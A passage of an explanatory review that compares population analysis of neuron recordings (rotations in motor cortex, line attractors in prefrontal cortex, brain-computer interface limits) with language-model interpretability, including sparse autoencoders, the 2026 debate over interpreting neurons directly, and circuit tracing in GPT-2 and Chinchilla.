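In the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the population's state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The plane of this rotation captured an average of 28% of the variation in the data, and two or three such planes together captured 50–70%. The state at the end of preparation largely determined the path that followed. Single neurons showed no similar order, since the reaches a neuron preferred during preparation had almost no relation to those it preferred during movement.

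A method designed to look for rotations might find them in any data, so the team ran several checks. Shuffled data and simulated neurons tuned to the speed and direction of the hand showed no rotation, and recordings from the monkeys' muscles showed only weak rotation.

Churchland and colleagues showed that a single reach could come from rotations, even though it isn't rhythmic. They simulated two brief rotations, one fast and one slow, and added the waves together. By changing the size and starting point of each rotation, but never its frequency, they reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Under their model, fast reaches should involve larger rotations but not faster ones. Recordings from two monkeys were consistent with this, and the rotations were slightly slower during fast reaches (8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey).

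This account explains why single neurons behave so confusingly and how preparation leads to movement. It doesn't identify the circuit that produces the rotation, which might arise within the motor cortex or from loops through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain. Other researchers have since found that rotations are weak or absent when monkeys grasp objects, so rotation is probably not a general principle of how the motor cortex controls the hand.

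### Choosing by one of two rules

A year later, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used state space to study a decision. Two monkeys watched dots on a screen for three-quarters of a second. The dots were a mix of red and green and drifted left or right, with varying clarity. A cue indicated whether color or motion mattered on each trial, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Since color could favor one target and motion the other, the monkey had to ignore the irrelevant feature.

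Many neuroscientists expected the brain to filter out the irrelevant half of the stimulus before it reached the prefrontal cortex. To test this, Mante and colleagues analyzed recordings of 388 single neurons and 1,014 sites that picked up several neurons at once. They combined the recordings as if they had all been made at the same time, although most came from separate sessions. They then fitted four axes in state space, one each for the monkey's choice, the motion, the color and the rule in force.

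While the monkey watched, the state moved gradually along the choice axis toward one target or the other. The dots also pushed it away from that axis, in one direction for motion and in another for color, whether or not that property mattered. In one monkey, strong motion that the animal should ignore pushed the state further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it should use. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on its choice. Any filtering of the irrelevant motion was therefore too weak to explain the monkey's behavior. In the second monkey, the evidence was the same for motion but ambiguous for color.

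The team then trained an artificial network on a similar task. They specified what it should do but not how, and its activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects. Because they had full access to this network, they could work out its method, which a two-number toy version illustrates:

dx₁/dt = k·x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

Here x₁ is the position along a line from one choice to the other, and x₂ is the distance from that line. The rule for the trial sets k to 1 when motion matters and −1 when color does. Suppose a brief pulse of motion evidence moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of color evidence moves it to (1, −1). As x₂ then fades to zero, x₁ changes by k times the value x₂ had just after the pulse.

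| Rule in force | State after a motion pulse fades | State after a color pulse fades |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Color | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both pulses first move the state one step toward the same choice. The step then doubles if the evidence is relevant and disappears if it isn't. The line is a line attractor, meaning that a state pushed off the line returns to it and stays where it lands. This lets the network accumulate evidence. The final position equals x₁ + k·x₂, measured right after the pulse, and Mante and colleagues call the direction of that weighted sum, (1, k), the selection vector. The real network had many units and a more complicated rule, but the line attractor and selection vector described its behavior well near the line.

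This explanation describes the steps of a computation and hardly mentions single neurons. It shows how a circuit could receive the same evidence under both rules but use it under only one. It doesn't establish whether the monkeys' brains work this way, because the team worked out the mechanism only in the artificial network.

### What a monkey can learn to do with its neurons

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether these patterns are only a convenient way to plot the data. They used a brain-computer interface, which converts neural activity directly into the movement of a cursor. Because the researchers chose the conversion, they knew exactly how each pattern would move the cursor.

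Suppose the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, and a cursor moves right in proportion to their summed activity. If the researchers reverse the cursor's direction, the monkey can adapt by using its old activity patterns for new purposes. If they instead make the cursor follow the difference between the two neurons, the cursor won't move until the neurons stop rising and falling together. Both changes are easy to program, but the second requires a pattern that the monkey's brain doesn't normally produce.

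The real experiment used 85 to 91 recorded signals from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. At the start of each day, the researchers estimated the ten dimensions that best described how the signals varied together, which they call the intrinsic manifold. They gave the monkey a mapping it could use easily, then switched to one either inside or outside those ten dimensions. The monkeys regained much of their control within hours in the 42 sessions with inside mappings, but learned little in the 54 sessions with outside mappings.

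The monkeys were briefly clumsy when the original mapping returned after an inside mapping, as people are when they take off distorting glasses. They were not clumsy after an outside mapping, which also suggests that they had learned little from it. The researchers made sure that both kinds of change disrupted control equally at first and required similar changes in single neurons, so the outside mappings were not simply bigger changes.

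This is good evidence that the low-dimensional pattern reflects a real limit on what the circuit can do in the short term. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that several days of practice might expand or shift the pattern, so the limit may not be permanent. They also decline to say how many dimensions the motor cortex "truly" has, because their daily estimates ranged from 4 to 16 and the number probably depends on what the animal is doing.

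Members of the same team later challenged animals to run a natural sequence of neural activity backward, as the University of Pittsburgh's *neural population activity is a one way highway* describes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the animals could not do it even with visual feedback and a reward. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes that such sequences may both reflect and limit how the brain computes. The animals' failure supports the idea that the sequences follow a rule built into the circuit, at least over the time the animals had to learn.

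### Recovery from the other side

*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) provides a different kind of causal test, in which researchers silenced one or both sides of the premotor cortex in mice. The paper starts from a problem with models that hold a memory through positive feedback. The feedback keeps activity going after the stimulus has ended, but it can also preserve mistakes. On a line attractor, for example, a shift in activity along the line persists whether evidence or an experimenter's laser caused it. A single network of this kind could easily lose its plan after a brief silencing.

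The mice's planning activity was much more robust than that, because a silenced side could recover the plan from the other side. An equation fitted only to the left side's activity could describe ordinary trials well and still fail to predict this recovery, unless its input u included a signal from the right.

### Information that is present but unused

Mante's experiment also illustrates the difference between information that can be decoded from neural activity and information the animal uses to make a decision. While the monkey judged color, a researcher could decode the motion of the dots from its prefrontal activity, but the motion barely affected its choice.

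Part of the problem is that a researcher can combine signals that no cell in the brain combines. In the first toy example, anyone with electrodes in both neurons can recover A. But if the next cell in the circuit receives input only from neuron 1, it can't recover A. A successful readout shows what an observer could learn from the recordings, but not what the circuit does with the signals.

Hu and colleagues cite similar findings in artificial networks. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require, and how accurately a probe recovers a property doesn't necessarily indicate how much the model relies on it. Measuring that reliance requires an intervention such as ablation. This limitation matters for anyone who hopes to use probes to detect bad behavior in a model.

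### Few dimensions, or a simple task?

Another objection is that activity may look simple because the experiment was simple. Mante's four axes correspond to the four things the researchers varied or measured. If the monkeys had also been choosing between foods or keeping track of a rival, describing the activity of the same neurons might have required many more axes. Averaging over repeated trials makes the activity look even simpler, because it removes whatever varied between trials.

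Later analyses of the same recordings found more structure. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted equations directly to the neurons' activity and needed 13 to 18 dimensions for the best fit. For one monkey, even the best fit captured only 27% of the variation, partly because the data were noisy and included neurons that hardly fired. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that each variable occupied several dimensions, and that an early phase of accumulating evidence was followed by a rotation in the neural activity.

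Defenders of population analysis can reply that an explanation of a choice may leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice. A few shared variables can also account for a lot of apparent variety. *Shared dynamics, diverse responses* (Musacchio, 2025) describes work by Genkin and colleagues on the premotor cortex, in which one shared decision variable underlies the varied responses of individual neurons. The interface experiments also show that at least some low-dimensional patterns limit what an animal can do, which wouldn't be expected if they were only by-products of a simple task. This answers the objection for the motor cortex over a few hours, but nobody has done an equivalent test of Mante's four axes.

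### The same path from different mechanisms

The most serious problem is that different mechanisms can produce the same path. Two signals that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart will trace a circle whether they come from the local circuit or from another area. Reducing the microprocessor's activity to six patterns also did not show how the chip processed information.

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues showed that this problem affects the prefrontal case. They fitted two kinds of model to the recordings. One kept the inputs the same under both rules and let the circuit's internal dynamics change, much as in the 2013 network. The other kept the dynamics fixed and let the inputs change. The two fitted about equally well and reproduced the paths that had seemed to rule out filtering. In the second model, irrelevant motion signals were on average 38% weaker than relevant ones, and irrelevant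 color signals 22% weaker. Combined with the fixed dynamics, these modest reductions were enough to produce the right choices.

The recordings do exclude some possibilities. For instance, a model in which the rule changed only the starting state fitted much worse. But the recordings can't show whether the rule changes the dynamics or the inputs. In one of their monkeys, Mante and colleagues had looked at a visual area that responds to motion and found no consistent effect of the rule, which slightly favors changing dynamics. A proper test would measure or alter the signals that enter the prefrontal cortex. Mante worked on both papers, so the later one is best read as a correction by researchers who use the same approach. The selection vector remains a good explanation of the artificial network and one well-specified hypothesis about the monkey.

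### What recordings across the brain add

If inputs matter this much, an account of one area can easily be incomplete. *Wide-Field Calcium Imaging of Neuronal Network Dynamics In Vivo* (Nietz, Popa and colleagues, 2022) reviews recordings that cover large parts of the mouse cortex at once. Moving a single whisker activates a wide stretch of cortex, and running changes activity in the visual cortex even in the dark.

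In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience labs, published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons from 279 areas of the mouse brain, made while the mice performed a simple visual decision task. Signals about the picture appeared first in the visual areas and then spread, while activity related to the upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere.

Finding a decision signal in one area is weak evidence that the area makes the decision. The area may have received the signal from elsewhere, or the signal may reflect the movement the animal is about to make. A local equation is still useful if researchers record the area's main inputs or show that those inputs don't matter, but a good fit alone doesn't show that f describes the local circuit.

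Whole-brain activity still has structure. *Organizing principles of whole-brain functional connectivity in zebrafish larvae* (Betzel, 2020) grouped the cells of 11 young fish into 256 small regions and measured which regions were active together. The patterns were similar across four kinds of visual stimulus and without any stimulus, and most differences were subtle changes in the strength of existing correlations. Describing activity by groups of neurons may therefore work for a whole brain too, though correlations don't show which region drives which.

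## Are sparse features the working parts of a language model?

Neuroscientists who study populations of neurons usually try to describe many neurons with a few directions. Researchers who study language models have mostly looked for many more directions than a layer has neurons. A monkey in an experiment has to track only a handful of variables, whereas a language model may need to represent anything people write about. If each direction stood for one property, these directions, or features, would be natural candidates for the model's working parts at the mesoscale. Since October 2026, however, researchers have argued publicly about whether neurons are better candidates.

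### Why researchers turned away from single neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when a rater scored the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project he started at OpenAI, also published in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

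The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can arise during training if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but has to keep track of three properties of a text. It could give each property a direction of its own:

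French = (1, 0), legal = (−0.6, 0.8), poetry = (−0.6, −0.8)

A legal text that is neither French nor poetry puts the two activations at (−0.6, 0.8). A linear readout along each direction then gives −0.6 for French, 1 for legal and −0.28 for poetry, so ignoring negative scores leaves the right answer. But a French legal text puts the activations at (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8), where French and legal each score 0.4 instead of 1. This interference occurs because the directions overlap, so the scheme works only if the properties rarely occur together. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to all three properties and might well call it uninterpretable.

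Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. The earlier toy neurons that fire at A + B and A − B are both mixed, but they represent only two properties, whose directions are at right angles. The properties therefore don't interfere with each other, and a researcher can separate them just by rotating the axes. This distinction matters in the current dispute because much of the evidence for superposition consisted of neurons that looked mixed.

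### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. They record a layer's activations on a large amount of text, and the autoencoder learns to rewrite each activation vector using a few features from a large dictionary. It does so in three steps:

1. Encode: score every feature in the dictionary with its own linear readout.
2. Keep few: set negative scores to zero. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the highest scores.
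3. Decode: multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, and add up the results.

In symbols, with x as the activation vector, f as the list of scores and d₁, d₂ and so on as the directions:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

W and b hold the coefficients and constants of the readouts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the readouts and directions to make this loss as small as possible:

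loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rewritten vector is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features are active or as they become stronger. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the three toy directions serve as both the dictionary and the readouts, and b is zero. If the activations are (−0.8, 1.9), the scores are −0.8 for French, 2 for legal and −1.04 for poetry. The negative scores become zero, so decoding uses only the legal direction and gives 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). The original differs from this reconstruction by (0.4, 0.3), a squared error of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the loss is 1.25.

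Adding French at a strength of 0.4 would cut the error to 0.09 but raise the penalty to 1.2, for a total loss of 1.29. The simpler description therefore has the lower loss, even though it fits less well. If the autoencoder understates legal at 1.75, the loss falls further, to about 1.19, so this kind of penalty also tends to distort estimates of a feature's strength.

The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is active and proposes a name.

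### What the features recover, and what they cost

The method found much that couldn't be seen in single neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, web requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights (*Understanding AI from the Inside*).

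An autoencoder can produce many sensible features and still miss things the model uses. In the toy example it leaves out (0.4, 0.3), which might be noise or a faint sign that the text is French. Researchers can test how much the omissions affect the model's predictions by replacing the real activations with the rewritten ones and running the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

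Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, points out that such drops in performance come from inserting an autoencoder at a single layer. Studying a circuit of features means inserting them at several layers, which could degrade the model further. He also thinks the usual way of reporting the drop makes it look smaller than it is. A model's loss measures how far off its predictions are, and improvements get harder as the loss falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more learning than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might therefore raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the list of features is complete.

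### Different dictionaries, different features

There is also no single list of features to complete, because researchers choose how many features the dictionary has, and that choice affects what the features are. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Some features in a larger dictionary held information that the smaller one lacked, while others were finer versions of features the smaller one already had. They then trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Enlarging a dictionary can therefore add missing information, but the resulting features may not be basic parts.

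Even when the dictionary size is fixed, the learned features depend partly on chance, because training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this instability among the method's known failures, along with duplicate features, dead features that never become active, and absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some inputs because a more specific feature responds instead.

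The training text can also shape the features. In the toy dictionary, suppose that every French text the autoencoder sees is also legal, and every legal text is French. The two properties then always appear together, at (0.4, 0.8). Describing this point with two features of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "French legal text" feature pointing in that direction reproduces the point exactly with a strength of about 0.89, so the penalty is only about 0.89λ. Training would favor the single feature, even if other parts of the model use the two properties separately.

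The features can still be useful. Two dictionaries may describe the same activations in different terms, and either might be good enough for a task such as detecting harmful requests. But it is hard to argue that an explanation describes the model's own parts if it depends on a feature that disappears when someone retrains the dictionary.

Some researchers doubt the method's assumption that directions correspond to concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that pushed a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two vectors that each steered toward their own task but steered toward an unrelated one when added together. These results conflict with the usual view that lengthening a vector strengthens the same concept and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Because Hewitt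 searched for these vectors, they may push models into states that ordinary text seldom produces. Still, they show that a direction's effect at one strength isn't enough to predict its effect at another.

### The case for going back to neurons

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped find. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, he also offers a simpler explanation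 of the neuron for cats and cars, arguing that it detects a V shape they share.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When he reduced the network's capacity, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

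For language models, his main explanation of neurons that still look mixed is recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new jobs during training, each extending an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had two arbitrary jobs.

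Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron may do something different at each. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand about 2–4%. He calls these audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, which could count as one job or several depending on how strict the rater is.

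Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. The following month, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

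Their first test measured how many neurons matter at a time. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then examined the neurons' roles in circuits. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though some really were polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and substituted these estimates, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage that activates a Colorado neuron is easy to tell from a random one. The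 second is more convincing because it tests the estimates inside the model, but it covers only strong activations.

Researchers outside Goodfire have reached some similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and the apostle John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In a second article, they found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, though better than keyword search.

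Neurons and learned features may also overlap more than the argument suggests. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, is a separate network trained to imitate the computation that a block of neurons performs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers have sometimes trained a transcoder to find parts that the original model already had as neurons.

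However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, the main directions of variation explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found the directions easier to interpret. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet lacks the improvements that made InceptionV1 interpretable, but then clean neurons would be a property of some architectures and not of neural networks in general.

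### How many neurons does each token need?

The 2.9% result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed at each token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened, less sharply, in all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

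| Model family | Size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when the count includes every active neuron. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact a shared expert that runs on every token. inneratom-ai puts the share of neurons kept at about 18% when that expert is included. Ranking all the active neurons together would lower the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

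Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how the router sorts tokens. In two such models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple grouping method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

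These results concern how many neurons work at once, so they are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function. A neuron can have a clear function and still be one of 286,000 involved in processing a single token. Reading a description of each of those neurons, at one second per description, would take a person more than three days.

Explaining one narrow behavior may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues, who built circuits for subject–verb agreement directly from neurons. These circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features and reproduced the model's behavior about as well. But subject–verb agreement is a simple rule, and explaining a decision to deceive a user might take more neurons.

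Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, according to *Media Monitor*. He said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His reply seems to contradict Cammarata directly, but the size of the problem helps reconcile their views, since most neurons could have a short description even if almost nobody knows what the model does with them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was milder, calling the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

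### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She thinks a well-trained model working near full capacity compresses features in the residual stream, which all the layers share, but not in the neurons, which are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks.

One of her reasons is that compression is much more necessary in the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the stream has 4,096 numbers, while the model's 32 layers contain about 459,000 neurons, each of which adds its own vector to the stream. At most 4,096 vectors can be at right angles to one another in that space, so most of the neurons' vectors have to overlap with others, even if every neuron has a single clear function.

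Linsefors also argues that if superposition were everywhere, interference would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Finally, she cites results from VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into parts. VPD yielded fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons, but if the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons.

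Heimersheim, a former researcher at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Apollo Research, replied to Cammarata before the measurements came out that he still thought superposition was more likely than not. He distinguishes two versions. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as in the French, legal and poetry example. It might also compute more functions than it has neurons, by spreading each function across many of them. Linsefors accepts something like the first in the stream but rejects the second in the neurons. Heimersheim expects the second as well, because language models seem to perform more separate computations, including fact lookups, than they have neurons.

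Shone and Dunlap's work suggests a possible way around that argument. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model might therefore store a fact as a combination of neurons with clear meanings, and there are far more combinations than neurons. However, nobody has shown that all of a model's facts fit this pattern.

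Heimersheim is also unconvinced by some of Cammarata's experiments. He argues that retraining a layer with only ten neurons and finding no superposition shows little, because superposition works well only with many neurons. He worries too that the examples on which a neuron fires most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. Tigges and colleagues have partly answered this by showing that weak activations have little effect on the average loss, but an average over ordinary text could hide weak activations that matter a lot in a few rare cases.

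A more controlled test may come from models whose parts researchers already know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a language model in which only a few neurons per block can be active at once. Its neurons are highly interpretable, so researchers can use them to check what autoencoders and similar methods recover. The paper also traces how compressing such a model produces polysemantic neurons. That supports the older view that limited capacity can cause polysemanticity, though it doesn't show how much of the polysemanticity in ordinary models has this cause.

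### What legible parts leave unexplained

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a model's neurons directly and avoid the reconstruction error of a learned dictionary. Two people who examine the same model will also be looking at the same neurons, since these don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. If Heimersheim is right, descriptions of single neurons will leave out computations that many neurons share, and researchers will need learned features or something better to find them. In both cases, they still have to explain how the parts work together.

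That is hard partly because the stream is crowded. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would leave misleading connections between them. In the toy model, "legal" adds (−0.6, 0.8) to the stream. A later component that detects poetry reads along (−0.6, −0.8), so it picks up −0.28 from "legal". A diagram of the weights would show a link from "legal" to the poetry component, but the link might exist only because the two directions have to share a small space.

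Turner and colleagues call such links interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. These links can be large even between components that are never active on the same text. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Leaving out the unused connections simplifies the diagram but makes the explanation depend on which text the researchers examined.

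This is a problem for anyone who wants to anticipate new behavior. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field began because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in situations nobody tested, and researchers hoped to foresee these by looking inside the models. A neuron's usual role, or a connection's inactivity on ordinary text, may not reliably indicate what happens out of distribution.

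The parts of the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied were also fully understood, but removing them one by one did not reveal how the processor worked. To better understand a language model, researchers need to find out which neurons or features act together on a given task, and in what order. One way is to draw attribution graphs, which trace an output back through the parts that contributed to it.

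## Why does tracing circuits not yet explain how a model behaves?

Researchers had been tracing circuits in language models by hand for several years before attribution graphs appeared in 2025. They chose a narrow behavior, looked for the components that affected it, and checked whether those components alone could produce it. This work has produced detailed accounts of how models handle particular prompts, but combining them into an account of how a model behaves in general has been much harder.

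### A circuit for choosing a name

In the best-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model almost always favors "Mary" over "John" as the next word.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They measured the behavior by the gap between the logits for the two names. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

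They then ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. Next, they ran the original sentence again, replaced one attention head's output with its output from the other run, and let the change reach the final scores without passing through other heads. If the gap shrank, the head had been helping to choose "Mary". After finding the heads that affected the scores directly, they looked for the heads that influenced those, working backward through the model.

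The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and has three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and signal where it first appeared.
2. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. That last group, the name movers, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with an average that carried no information about which name was right. The remaining heads preserved 87% of the gap. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, it should struggle when both names are repeated. To check this, the researchers added a sentence in the middle that mentioned Mary a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

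But the account covers only attention heads. When the researchers removed all the neuron layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the neurons contribute something that the three steps leave out.

The three steps may also be wrong as a general description of what the heads do. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of sentence that it should fail on if the description is right. The circuit still worked, and did much better than the full model. Most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they had on the original sentences. Wang and colleagues' explanation therefore did not predict when the heads they had found would succeed.

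### Changing the labels on a multiple-choice question

GPT-2 Small was tiny even in 2022, so a team at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the letter beside it in multiple-choice questions, but not how it works out which answer is right. Giving the letter is a separate skill. A version with 7 billion weights scored 32% when judged on the text of its answers but only 26% when it had to give the letter, which is close to guessing among four options.

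Just 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and neuron layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favoring the right answer's letter. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The researchers compressed the information these heads use to pick a letter into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that this information represented an item's place in a list, such as "the second option".

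If so, the options' labels shouldn't matter. The three-dimensional account still held when the researchers changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute at all, though this test is less informative because Chinchilla did badly on those questions. Still, the results with random letters show that the heads use something more specific than position in a list, and Lieberum and colleagues call their explanation only partial.

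### How an attribution graph works

Both projects took a lot of manual work and treated whole heads or layers as the parts. Attribution graphs use much smaller parts and don't require guessing in advance what the circuit does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build them in four stages.

Circuit tracing begins with training a replacement model, in which sparse features replace the neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, where each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features. In a test on a smaller model, the replacement picked the same next token as the original in only about half of cases, on prompts chosen so that the original was right but not very confident.

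The researchers then correct the replacement for a single prompt. At each layer, they record the difference between its output and the original's, and add this back as "error nodes". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head draws on, and hold them fixed. The replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt only because of these corrections.

Next they calculate how much each active feature adds to the features after it:

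contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

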